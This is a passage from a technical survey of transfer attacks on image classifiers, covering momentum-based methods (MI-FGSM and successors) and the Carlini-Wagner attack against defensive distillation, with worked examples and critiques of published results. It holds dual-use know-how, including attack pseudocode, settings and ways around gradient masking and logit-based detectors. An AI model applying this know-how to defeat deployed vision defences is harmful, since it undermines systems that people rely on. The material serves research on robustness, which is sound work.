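The sign step then moves every pixel by α, regardless of the size of its entry in m. As with BIM, the first clip has no effect when α = ε/T, but an attacker who picks a larger step size needs it. The published algorithm omits this clip, while the conference poster by Dong and colleagues includes it.

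The targeted version differs in the same way as targeted FGSM. For an L2 budget, m divided by its own L2 norm replaces sign(m).

### A worked example

Suppose an image has two pixels, μ = 1, and the surrogate's gradients over four steps are (1, 3), (1, −2), (1, 3) and (1, −2).

| Step | Gradient | Normalised | Running sum m | BIM's move | MI-FGSM's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) | (+α, +α) | (+α, +α) |
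| 2 | (1, −2) | (0.33, −0.67) | (0.58, 0.08) | (+α, −α) | (+α, +α) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.83, 0.83) | (+α, +α) | (+α, +α) |
| 4 | (1, −2) | (0.33, −0.67) | (1.17, 0.17) | (+α, −α) | (+α, +α) |

BIM ends at (4α, 0), with the second pixel back at its starting value. MI-FGSM ends at (4α, 4α), which is a corner of the box if α = ε/4. The second pixel's positive gradients slightly outweigh its negative ones (0.75 against 0.67). MI-FGSM's running sum retains this difference, while BIM discards it by taking the sign of each gradient separately.

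This only works if μ is high enough. At the second step, the sum for the second pixel is 0.75μ − 0.67, which is negative for any μ below about 0.89. Below that value, the pixel alternates exactly as it does under BIM.

The example fixes the gradients in advance, but on a real surrogate the two attacks reach different points after the second step and get different gradients from then on. The kinked toy surrogate, with margin 3x₁ + |x₂ − 0.2| − 2x₃, shows this. BIM hovers around the kink at x₂ = 0.2, while MI-FGSM with μ = 1 overshoots to 0.09 before the gradient sum changes sign, and is back at 0.15 after ten steps. Its margin on the surrogate is −0.55, nearly as low as BIM's −0.58. On the target its margin is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for BIM and −0.2 for FGSM, so it gets closer to fooling the target than BIM but still fails.

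### The original experiments

Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on four normally trained ImageNet models (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152). They tested each set on all four models and on three models defended by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. The budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, BIM and MI-FGSM took 10 steps, and μ was 1.

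FGSM succeeded against its own surrogates on 55% to 73% of the images, and the two iterative attacks succeeded against theirs on more than 98%. The next table gives transfer rates, averaged separately over the three other ordinary models and the three defended models.

| Surrogate | Ordinary: FGSM | Ordinary: BIM | Ordinary: MI-FGSM | Defended: FGSM | Defended: BIM | Defended: MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
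| Inception v3 | 26.6% | 19.6% | 44.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| Inception v4 | 28.8% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 28.8% | 27.1% | 60.8% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 30.2% | 23.5% | 49.1% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 18.9% |

MI-FGSM roughly doubles BIM's transfer rate in every case. FGSM's lead over BIM is smaller and less consistent. When the target was Inception v3, BIM transferred better than FGSM from both Inception v4 (35.8% against 32.7%) and Inception-ResNet v2 (37.8% against 32.6%), perhaps because the three architectures are related. Even MI-FGSM usually fails against the defended models, and Dong and colleagues call it ineffective against them when it runs on a single surrogate.

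They then varied one setting at a time, always with Inception v3 as the surrogate. As they raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the transfer rate rose to a single peak near 1 and then fell. The rate is lower at both ends because the attack there is close to a simpler one. At μ = 0 it is BIM. As μ grows, the first gradient gains weight, and at μ = 2, after ten steps, it has 512 times the weight of the last gradient and more than all the later ones combined. Every step then goes mostly in the first gradient's direction, so the attack acts like FGSM split into small steps. MI-FGSM is more than a compromise between BIM and FGSM, because at μ = 1 it transfers far better than either.

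"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 and found that BIM's transfer rate gradually fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high. It also raised the perturbation budget from 1 to 40, with a step size of 1, and measured transfer to ResNet-152. The transfer rates of FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM all rose about linearly with the budget. MI-FGSM's rose fastest, so it needs a smaller change to reach a given transfer rate.

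### Steadier or just larger?

To find out why momentum helps, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive steps, which is 1 when two steps point the same way. The similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for BIM. They suggest that steadier steps carry the input past small regions where only the surrogate makes a mistake.

The improved transfer may also have a simpler explanation. Steps in similar directions add up, so momentum makes the final perturbation longer in the L2 norm, and a longer perturbation may do more damage to any model. In the worked example, BIM's perturbation has length 4α and MI-FGSM's has length 5.7α, although both stay within the same L-infinity budget. The L2 version of the attack also transferred better than its momentum-free counterpart, but this doesn't rule out perturbation length as the cause, because its steps have a fixed length and a zigzagging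 path still ends nearer its start than a straight one.

A fair test would compare the attacks using perturbations of equal L2 length, but Dong and colleagues don't report one. The confound from unequal lengths also matters for the later attacks, nearly all of which build on MI-FGSM.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set budgets between 4 and 16, and scored each attack against every defence submitted by other teams. The untargeted entry used 10 steps, while the targeted entry used 40 steps for budgets below 8 and 20 for larger ones. Both entries kept μ at 1.

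The wins show that the method worked against defences its designers had not seen. They are weaker evidence about momentum by itself, because both entries also attacked several surrogates at once.

MI-FGSM has since become a standard component of transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues use it as the default back-end attack in their 2026 benchmark when they test methods that change other parts of the attack, such as the input, the loss function or the surrogate.

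### Looking ahead before each step

Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a model. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) spelled out the analogy in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data and the target to the test data. An example that fools only the surrogate has overfitted, so techniques that help trained models generalise might also help attacks transfer.

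The trick they tried was Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a variant of momentum from 1983. Most of the next step is already known before the attack computes the new gradient, because the old sum largely determines it. Their attack, NI-FGSM, therefore computes the gradient at the point where the old sum is heading:

x_ahead = x_adv + α · μ · m

The rest of the method is the same as MI-FGSM, and it takes the same amount of computation. If the accumulated gradient is about to carry the input over a ridge in the loss, the gradient from the far side can correct it one step sooner.

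As written, NI-FGSM's formula makes the look-ahead too small to change the gradient much. After ten steps, the absolute values in m add up to at most 10, spread over the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image. With α = 1.6, the average look-ahead is then less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level. Code that divides the gradient by its mean absolute value instead of the sum lengthens the look-ahead to one or more full steps. It leaves MI-FGSM unchanged, because multiplying m by a positive constant doesn't change its sign. The published gains probably depend on a scaling like this, so anyone reimplementing NI-FGSM should check it.

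NI-FGSM's gains over MI-FGSM are moderate. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, ran both attacks at the usual settings. Adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 43.6% of the time with MI-FGSM and 51.7% with NI-FGSM. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM's success rates ranged from 3.6 points above MI-FGSM's to 0.8 points below. The two attacks did about equally well against defended models.

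### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Momentum and look-ahead use gradients only from points on or near the attack's own path. Wang and He also sample the surroundings. At each step they draw 20 random points around the current input, with each pixel up to 1.5ε away, average their gradients and subtract the gradient at the input itself:

v = (average gradient at the 20 points) − (gradient at x_adv)

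The gradient variance v is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance. At the next step, the attack adds v to the new gradient before normalising. If the gradient at the input has barely changed since the previous step, it cancels the subtracted term in v and leaves roughly the average gradient over the neighbourhood. The attack then climbs a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss, in which narrow peaks mostly disappear.

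Combining this with MI-FGSM gives VMI-FGSM, which includes the earlier attacks as special cases. Shrinking the neighbourhood to a point gives MI-FGSM, setting μ to 0 as well gives BIM, and taking a single step gives FGSM.

VMI-FGSM improves transfer much more than Nesterov momentum does. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the transfer rate to Inception v4 rose from 43.6% to 71.7%, and the rate against one of the defended models rose from 13.1% to 32.8%. Success on the surrogate stayed at 100%. But VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step and MI-FGSM computes one. Wang and He gave the attacks equal numbers of steps, so VMI-FGSM used 21 times as many gradient computations as MI-FGSM.

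### Looking for flat maxima

A second group of methods builds flatness into the objective. These attacks search for a region where the surrogate's loss is high and changes little, on the theory that adversarial examples from such a region are more likely to fool other models.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, subtract a penalty for steepness:

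maximise J(x′) − λ · (largest ‖∇J‖₂ near x′)

In a first check, approximating the penalty at one random nearby point per step raised the average success rate against seven black-box models by 5.3% for BIM and 7.2% for MI-FGSM.

The exact penalty is too expensive, because finding the largest gradient in a region means searching the region, and following the slope of a gradient's length requires second derivatives. Their attack, PGN (for "penalizing gradient norm"), avoids both. It replaces the search with random sampling and estimates the second derivatives from two ordinary gradients. Let u be a unit vector pointing directly downhill from a sampled point x′. Then the slope of the penalised loss is approximately

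(1 − δ) · ∇J(x′) + δ · ∇J(x′ + αu), where δ = λ/α

With PGN's setting of δ = 0.5, this is the plain average of the gradient at x′ and the gradient a short step downhill from it. PGN averages the result over 20 sampled points and adds it to MI-FGSM's running sum. This requires 40 gradient computations per step. The samples can lie up to 3ε from the current input, or 48 brightness levels at the usual budget.

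PGN's printed algorithm divides the downhill step by the gradient's L1 norm, so it has the same scaling problem as NI-FGSM. If it is implemented as printed, the points before and after the step almost coincide, and PGN becomes a plain average of gradients at random neighbours. Part of its success may therefore come from the averaging rather than the penalty.

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, describe flatness using the loss values themselves. Their attack, NCS, maximises the average loss over 20 sampled points minus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation. Late in an attack, most random samples have similar losses, so the deviation term has little effect. NCS therefore shifts each sample slightly in a direction that lowers the objective before using it.

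Finding that direction properly would take extra gradients, so NCS reuses those from the previous two steps. This reduces the computation to 20 gradients per step, half of PGN's. Qiu and colleagues also prove that PGN is approximately a special case of NCS with a small neighbourhood and no shift. They later revised the work under the name Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF).

According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* (2025), attacks with these inner sampling loops gain generality across models but lose attack strength. Any such loss is hard to see in success rates on a single surrogate, because these often stay at 100%.

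### Replacing the sign function

All the attacks so far end with a sign step. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, December 2025) proposes replacing it. The paper starts from the observation that taking the sign of a number means dividing it by its absolute value. Each pixel's entry in m is therefore divided by its own size, so an entry that has nearly cancelled out moves its pixel as far as a large one does.

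Their attack, AdaMI, divides by a scale with some memory. For each pixel i it keeps a running average of the squared entries of m:

v_i = β · v_i + (1 − β) · m_i²

and it moves the pixel by α · m_i / √v_i. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Setting β = 0 gives MI-FGSM again. In the worked example, with β = 0.5 and a constant α, the second pixel moves by 1.41α, 0.22α, 1.29α and 0.35α instead of by α each time. It takes short steps when the evidence is weak. A step can now exceed α, so the budget clip is no longer optional.

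AdaMI resembles Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks, but it averages the squares of the running sum rather than the squares of the gradients. Lin and colleagues had already suggested trying Adam.

Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges to the best possible loss, and they note that sign steps can fail to converge even on simple problems. The proof assumes that the loss is concave within the budget, which may not hold for a neural network. It also applies to the average of all the points on the path, while the attack returns the last one.

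Their experiments compare most of the attacks in this section on one surrogate, ResNet-34, with ε = 8/255 and 10 steps. Swin-T is a vision transformer, a very different type of network from the surrogate. FID (Fréchet Inception distance) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a higher value means the attacked images differ more from the originals. The gradient counts follow from each attack's standard settings.

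| Attack | Gradients per step | Transfer to Inception v3 | Transfer to Swin-T | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1 | 20.6% | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 36.8% | 25.9% | 30.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 38.1% | 27.4% | 31.6 |
| AdaMI | 1 | 38.4% | 28.0% | 34.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 48.4% | 36.4% | 40.5 |
| PGN | 40 | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.4 |
| NCS | 20 | 62.8% | 49.5% | 60.7 |
| NCS with the adaptive step | 20 | 64.5% | 52.2% | 63.5 |

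The adaptive step adds about two points. That is a small gain on 1,000 images, but it recurs across most of the attacks and targets tested, and the step takes almost no extra time. Sampling the neighbourhood adds far more, and NCS took about 14 times as long to run as MI-FGSM.

The FID column raises the doubt about perturbation size again, because every increase in transfer in this table comes with an increase in FID at the same L-infinity budget. The newer attacks find perturbations that fool more models, but they also change the images more, and the usual budget doesn't measure that difference.

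### Universal patches and frames

Momentum doesn't help in every kind of transfer attack. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) tested it on universal patches, which are squares of 50 by 50 pixels that the attacker may colour freely. A patch has to make the model predict a chosen class on any image, wherever the attacker places it. The paper also tested universal frames, which cover only the border of the image.

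Each pattern was optimised over 200 training images for 1,000 steps, with PGD and with MI-FGSM at μ = 1. Patches were placed at new random positions at every step. A VGG network and a ResNet served in turn as surrogate and target.

| Pattern and surrogate | PGD, surrogate | MI-FGSM, surrogate | PGD, target | MI-FGSM, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, VGG | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, ResNet | 94.9% | 92.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
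| Frame, VGG | 99.4% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Frame, ResNet | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The surrogate columns show results on images not used in the optimisation. MI-FGSM does slightly worse than PGD in those columns in all four rows, and also on the target in the only row where anything transfers. The target rates are averages over ten chosen classes, so one or two classes could account for a gap of two points.

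Croce and colleagues point out that the original evidence for momentum came from a different setting, in which each image had its own small perturbation. This difference is a plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it here. Averaging over 200 images already steadies the gradient, so momentum adds less stability. A patch pixel can also take any value, and 1,000 steps of 0.05 can cross the full range from 0 to 1 fifty times, so PGD has no unused budget that momentum could help it use.

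## The smallest change that flips the logits: Carlini-Wagner

Unlike the four fixed-budget attacks, Carlini-Wagner solves the minimum-norm problem. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally trained a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. The method relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

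p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A high temperature pushes the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. The defender then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100, and sets its temperature back to 1 before using it.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother classifier. For fixed logits, every derivative of the softmax output contains a factor of 1/T, and the second network learns from the recorded probabilities which classes resemble each other. They tested the defence with JSMA, a targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time. Its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

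*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gave an explanation for the tiny gradients that was less favorable to the defense. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, which leads the network to learn logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. The softmax then gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds the gradient to zero.

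Multiplying the toy surrogate's weights by 100 produces the same effect. Its predictions and decision boundary stay the same, but its margin at x rises from 1.2 to 120. The cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which is now about 10⁻⁵² and rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM, which uses only its sign, leaves the input unchanged.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines gradient masking as a defence that keeps a model from revealing meaningful gradients. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that defensive distillation fits this description. The adversarial examples still exist, but attacks that rely on the masked gradient can't find them.

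Carlini and Wagner's first fix was to divide the logits by T before the softmax and make two minor changes to JSMA. On a network distilled at T = 100, the attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

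Carlini and Wagner report that dividing by T did not repair FGSM, and they could not explain why. Their full attack avoids the problem by not using the softmax.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The attack needs a function f that is zero or less exactly when the model predicts the chosen class t. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates. The most effective was

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0 )

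where Z_i is the logit of class i. The function measures how far the chosen class trails its strongest rival, and it is zero once the chosen class has caught up. Large logits do not make its gradient vanish. On the toy surrogate with its weights multiplied by 100, the gradient becomes 100 times larger.

The attack then minimises the distance plus a penalty:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and two of the rejected candidates did badly because no single c suited them. For one of these, the cross-entropy for class t, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, when the attack should be reducing the distance. Logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version,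 so with a logit-based loss one value of c can work for the whole search.

On MNIST, with target classes chosen at random, the attack always succeeded with either the logit penalty or cross-entropy, but the average L2 change was 3.47 with the logit penalty and 4.35 with cross-entropy. When the same penalty was computed from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded on only 44% of images.

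### The L2 attack step by step

The final version adds the confidence κ and rewrites the image in terms of a new variable w:

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

In pseudocode, for pixel values from 0 to 1:

```
best = none;  c = a starting value
repeat 20 times:
    w = the value for which x_adv equals x
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x_adv = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
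        loss  = ‖x_adv − x‖₂² + c · f(x_adv)
        take one Adam step on w to lower the loss
        if class t leads by κ and x_adv is closer to x than best:
            best = x_adv
    if class t led by κ in this round: lower c
    otherwise: raise c
return best
```

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives an image with pixels in the valid range, and the optimiser needs no clipping. Clipping after every step, as BIM does, interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. If the clipping is inside the objective instead, a pixel pushed past the limit has zero gradient and may never come back.

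Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was the fastest. Adam came within 5% of the optimum after 1,000 steps in 92% of runs, and Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps for completeness.

The outer loop searches for c. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never reaches the chosen class. If c is too large, the attack crosses the boundary by whatever route lowers f fastest and ends up further from the original image than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. Twenty rounds of 10,000 steps take 200,000 gradient computations per image, while MI-FGSM at its usual settings takes 10.

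The confidence κ determines where the search stops. With κ = 0, the penalty disappears when the chosen class's logit equals the highest of the other logits. The distance term then pulls the image back towards the original, so it ends up almost exactly on the surrogate's decision boundary. With a positive κ, the penalty remains until the chosen class's logit exceeds all the others by at least κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for white-box attacks and raised it only for transfer.

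Carlini and Wagner also accounted for rounding. The optimiser works with continuous values, but a stored image has whole-number brightness levels, and rounding to those levels can undo a very small change, though it matters much less for larger ones. They rounded every image before scoring it and, where rounding had weakened the attack, adjusted one pixel at a time to restore it. A transfer attacker who sends the target an ordinary image file faces the same problem.

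The original attack is always targeted. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a substitute for targeting every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input. It needs less computation but is often less accurate. In a direct untargeted version, f is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, again with a floor at −κ.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

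The L0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f, restores the least useful pixel to its original value and freezes it. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed using only the unfrozen pixels.

Gradient descent has a different difficulty with the L-infinity norm, which depends only on the largest change. Reducing the change to one pixel can leave another pixel with the largest change, and the search can swing back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and reduce it by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

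### How strong it is on its own model

All three versions succeeded on every image tested, on both ordinary and distilled networks. On ordinary networks, the L2 attack found much smaller changes than DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly steps towards the boundary of a linear approximation of the network. For untargeted attacks on Inception v3, its average L2 change was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The L-infinity version had a smaller advantage over BIM, and with the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, BIM needed a slightly smaller change (0.0078 compared with 0.0092).

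Distillation made the L2 attack somewhat harder. With random target classes, the average change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, but 0.60 is still very small. The distillation temperature had no effect on MNIST, where its correlation with the average change was −0.05 across values from 1 to 100.

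Newer attacks have overtaken Carlini-Wagner at finding small changes. *AttackBench* gives each attack an optimality score by comparing the size of its changes with the smallest found by more than 100 implementations. Every attack gets 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so the benchmark had to shorten Carlini-Wagner's default schedule. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best L2 attacks scored 98.9%. Carlini-Wagner scored 96.0% in the AdvLib library, 84.8% in ART and 65.3% in TorchAttacks. Its L-infinity version ranked among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent performers.

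The spread between libraries is also a problem for transfer studies, because an implementation that searches poorly returns larger changes than necessary, and these may well transfer better. Two papers' results for "Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0" may therefore come from noticeably different perturbations.

### Carlini-Wagner on the toy example

With two classes, f is the surrogate's margin w·x, with a floor at −κ, where w is the weight vector. The shortest way to lower a linear margin is to move directly against w. The length of w is √14 ≈ 3.74, so removing the whole margin of 1.2 takes a step of length 1.2/3.74 ≈ 0.32.

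Minimising the distance plus the penalty leaves a surrogate margin of 1.2 − 7c until the margin reaches its floor of zero, at about c = 0.17. With c = 0.1 the margin is still 0.5 and the attack fails. Any larger c than 0.17 gives the same result, because a linear model has no curvature that could send a greedy search in the wrong direction.

| Attack | Final input | L2 norm of change | Surrogate margin | Target margin |
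|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | (0.24, 0.21, 0.47) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.74 | (0.08, 0.16, 0.58) | 0.52 | −0.74 | −0.09 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1 | (0.03, 0.14, 0.61) | 0.59 | −1 | −0.27 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | (0.2, 0, 0.6) | 0.52 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

At κ = 0 the attack succeeds on the surrogate but leaves the target with a margin of 0.44. The target's boundary is 0.43 away from x, so a change of length 0.32 can't reach it in any direction.

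In the second row, Carlini-Wagner's change has the same L2 norm as FGSM's, and the example transfers. Increasing the norm from 0.32 to 0.52 lowers the target's margin by 0.53. Switching from Carlini-Wagner's direction to FGSM's at that norm lowers it by only another 0.11. In this example, the attack fails to transfer at κ = 0 because the change is too small, and any κ above 0.62 is enough to fool the target.

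The toy example also shows that the meaning of κ depends on the surrogate, because κ is measured in logits. If we again multiply the surrogate's weights by 100, requiring a lead of 1 increases the change only from 0.321 to 0.323, and the target's margin stays at 0.44. The attacker would need κ = 100 to get the result that κ = 1 gave with the original weights.

### The original transfer experiment

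Papernot and colleagues had themselves pointed out that an attacker could train their own network and transfer adversarial examples from it. Carlini and Wagner used this method to break distillation a second time, without needing gradients from the distilled network.

Carlini and Wagner first measured transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained on half of the training data. As they raised κ from 0 to 40, the transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they replaced the target with a network distilled at T = 100, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

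Distillation therefore made the target harder to fool, but not by enough to protect it. The two κ values are comparable because the surrogate was an ordinary network in both cases, so its logits were on a normal scale. The larger κ also fits the white-box results, in which distilled networks required somewhat larger changes.

Carlini and Wagner recommend this as a general test of defences. A defence that hides its gradients may stop every direct attack and still fail on high-confidence examples made on an unprotected network. The experiment is limited evidence about transfer attacks in general, because MNIST is an easy dataset and the surrogate and target had the same architecture. Mao and colleagues later found that raising κ helped little against commercial cloud services.

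### Transfer at κ = 0 and κ = 30

*TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) compared Carlini-Wagner with PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PGD ran for 40 steps with a budget of 8/255, and Carlini-Wagner ran for 100 steps. In each comparison, the surrogate and target had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The transfer rates count only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and whose adversarial versions fooled the surrogate.

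The next table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "SGD" (stochastic gradient descent) and "Adam" refer to the optimisers that trained the networks, not the ones that ran the attack.

| Attack | SGD: transfer | SGD: L2 norm | Adam: transfer | Adam: L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 1.41 | 98.2% | 1.43 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 | 3.7% | 0.28 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 3.1% | 0.14 |
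| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 | 25.1% | 0.27 |

At κ = 0, Carlini-Wagner fooled the surrogate on almost every image and the target on about one in 25. Raising κ to 30 brought its transfer rate close to PGD's on the SGD-trained networks, but made the changes more than five times as long. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the poor transfer at κ = 0 to the attack's tendency to produce low-confidence examples tailored to one network.

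On the Adam-trained networks, the same κ gave a transfer rate of only 25%. A lead of 30 logits required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.27 on these networks and 0.99 on the others, so logits probably rise much more steeply in the Adam-trained networks, as they do in a distilled network. The attack met its confidence requirement and stopped while the perturbation was still small, which may explain the low transfer rate.

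If this explanation is right, transfer should depend on the surrogate's optimiser and not the target's. Ravikumar and colleagues also tested pairs trained with different optimisers. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 30 transferred 88.3% of the time from an SGD-trained surrogate to an Adam-trained target, and 14.9% of the time in the opposite direction. PGD, whose perturbation size depends on its budget and not on the logits, stayed above 90% in both directions.

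The size of the change does not fully explain transfer, though. On the Adam-trained networks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 30 made changes of nearly the same average length (0.28 and 0.27), but DeepFool's transfer rate was 3.7% and Carlini-Wagner's was 25.1%. DeepFool stops once it crosses the boundary, while Carlini-Wagner went well past it, which seems to have helped its changes transfer to the target.

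PGD does not always transfer better than Carlini-Wagner. On SGD-trained VGG-11 networks with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), Carlini-Wagner with κ = 30 transferred 86.8% of the time with an L2 norm of 1.04, while PGD transferred 83.0% of the time with a norm of 1.51. On plain VGG-11 networks, the published rates are 95.1% for Carlini-Wagner and 58.6% for PGD. However, the counts behind the 95.1% list more images transferring than the attack produced, so the two counts have probably been swapped.

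None of these comparisons holds the perturbation size equal. At κ = 30 on the SGD-trained ResNets, Carlini-Wagner made a smaller change than PGD in the L2 norm but a larger one in the L-infinity norm (0.086, almost three times PGD's budget of 0.031). The results show that Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 is a poor choice for transfer, but not which attack transfers better for a given amount of visible change.

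### High confidence can be conspicuous

A large κ can also make an adversarial example easier to detect. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, made examples on ResNet-50 with κ = 40. The predicted probability reached 100% within a few steps, but the winning logit kept rising, and rose more than under BIM. The probabilities don't show this continued rise because softmax output can't go above 1.

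Their detector sets a limit for each class from the logits of correctly classified training images. The limit is the 75th percentile of those logits plus a multiple of the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With a multiple of 3, the detector wrongly flagged 0.009% of genuine ImageNet images on ResNet-50.

Ozbulak and colleagues made and tested these examples on the same network. The logits are abnormal because the examples were optimised against that network, so a transferred example may produce much more ordinary logits in its target. The detector is therefore a clearer threat to white-box attackers than to transfer attackers.

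### PGD with a "CW loss"

Many papers use "CW" for something other than the attack described above. They take the logit margin from Carlini and Wagner's objective and put it into a fixed-budget attack in place of cross-entropy:

maximise max_{i≠y} Z_i(x′) − Z_y(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

This version moves by the sign of the gradient and can use the whole perturbation budget. It has no distance term, tanh change of variables or search over c.

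*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) uses the clear name PGDCW. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) runs the "CW loss" with a different optimiser on 64 robust models, which shows that the loss can be used without the rest of the original attack. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) calls its margin-based procedure "CW" and sets κ = 50. Its printed formula subtracts κ from the margin but has no floor, so κ is a constant that does not affect the gradient.

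On the toy surrogate, BIM or PGD with the CW margin loss and long enough steps produces an example that transfers, but the full CW attack at κ = 0 produces one that doesn't. The margin's gradient has the same signs as the cross-entropy gradient, so BIM and PGD end at FGSM's corner. On real networks, examples made with the margin loss can transfer differently from those made with cross-entropy within the same budget.

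A reader can usually tell from the settings whether a result comes from the full attack or from PGD with the margin loss. The full attack is reported with a κ, a search over c and an average L2 distance, while a "CW" result with an L-infinity budget and a step size is almost certainly PGD with the margin loss. Because these are different attacks, poor transfer by the full attack at κ = 0 is not evidence against the margin loss.

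## Cross-entropy, logit margin and target logit as objectives for transfer

BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM all use the gradient of a loss, which can be cross-entropy, the logit margin or a single logit without any change to the steps, clipping or momentum. The choice among these three losses barely changes the transfer rate of untargeted attacks, but it can change that of targeted attacks by tens of percentage points.

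### What each loss does to the logits

By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss L with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = (∂L/∂z₁) · ∇ₓz₁ + … + (∂L/∂z_K) · ∇ₓz_K

The surrogate determines each ∇ₓz_i, the direction in pixel space that raises logit i fastest. The loss only supplies the weights ∂L/∂z_i on these gradients, so two losses can be compared by their weights.

Cross-entropy can be written as

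J = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

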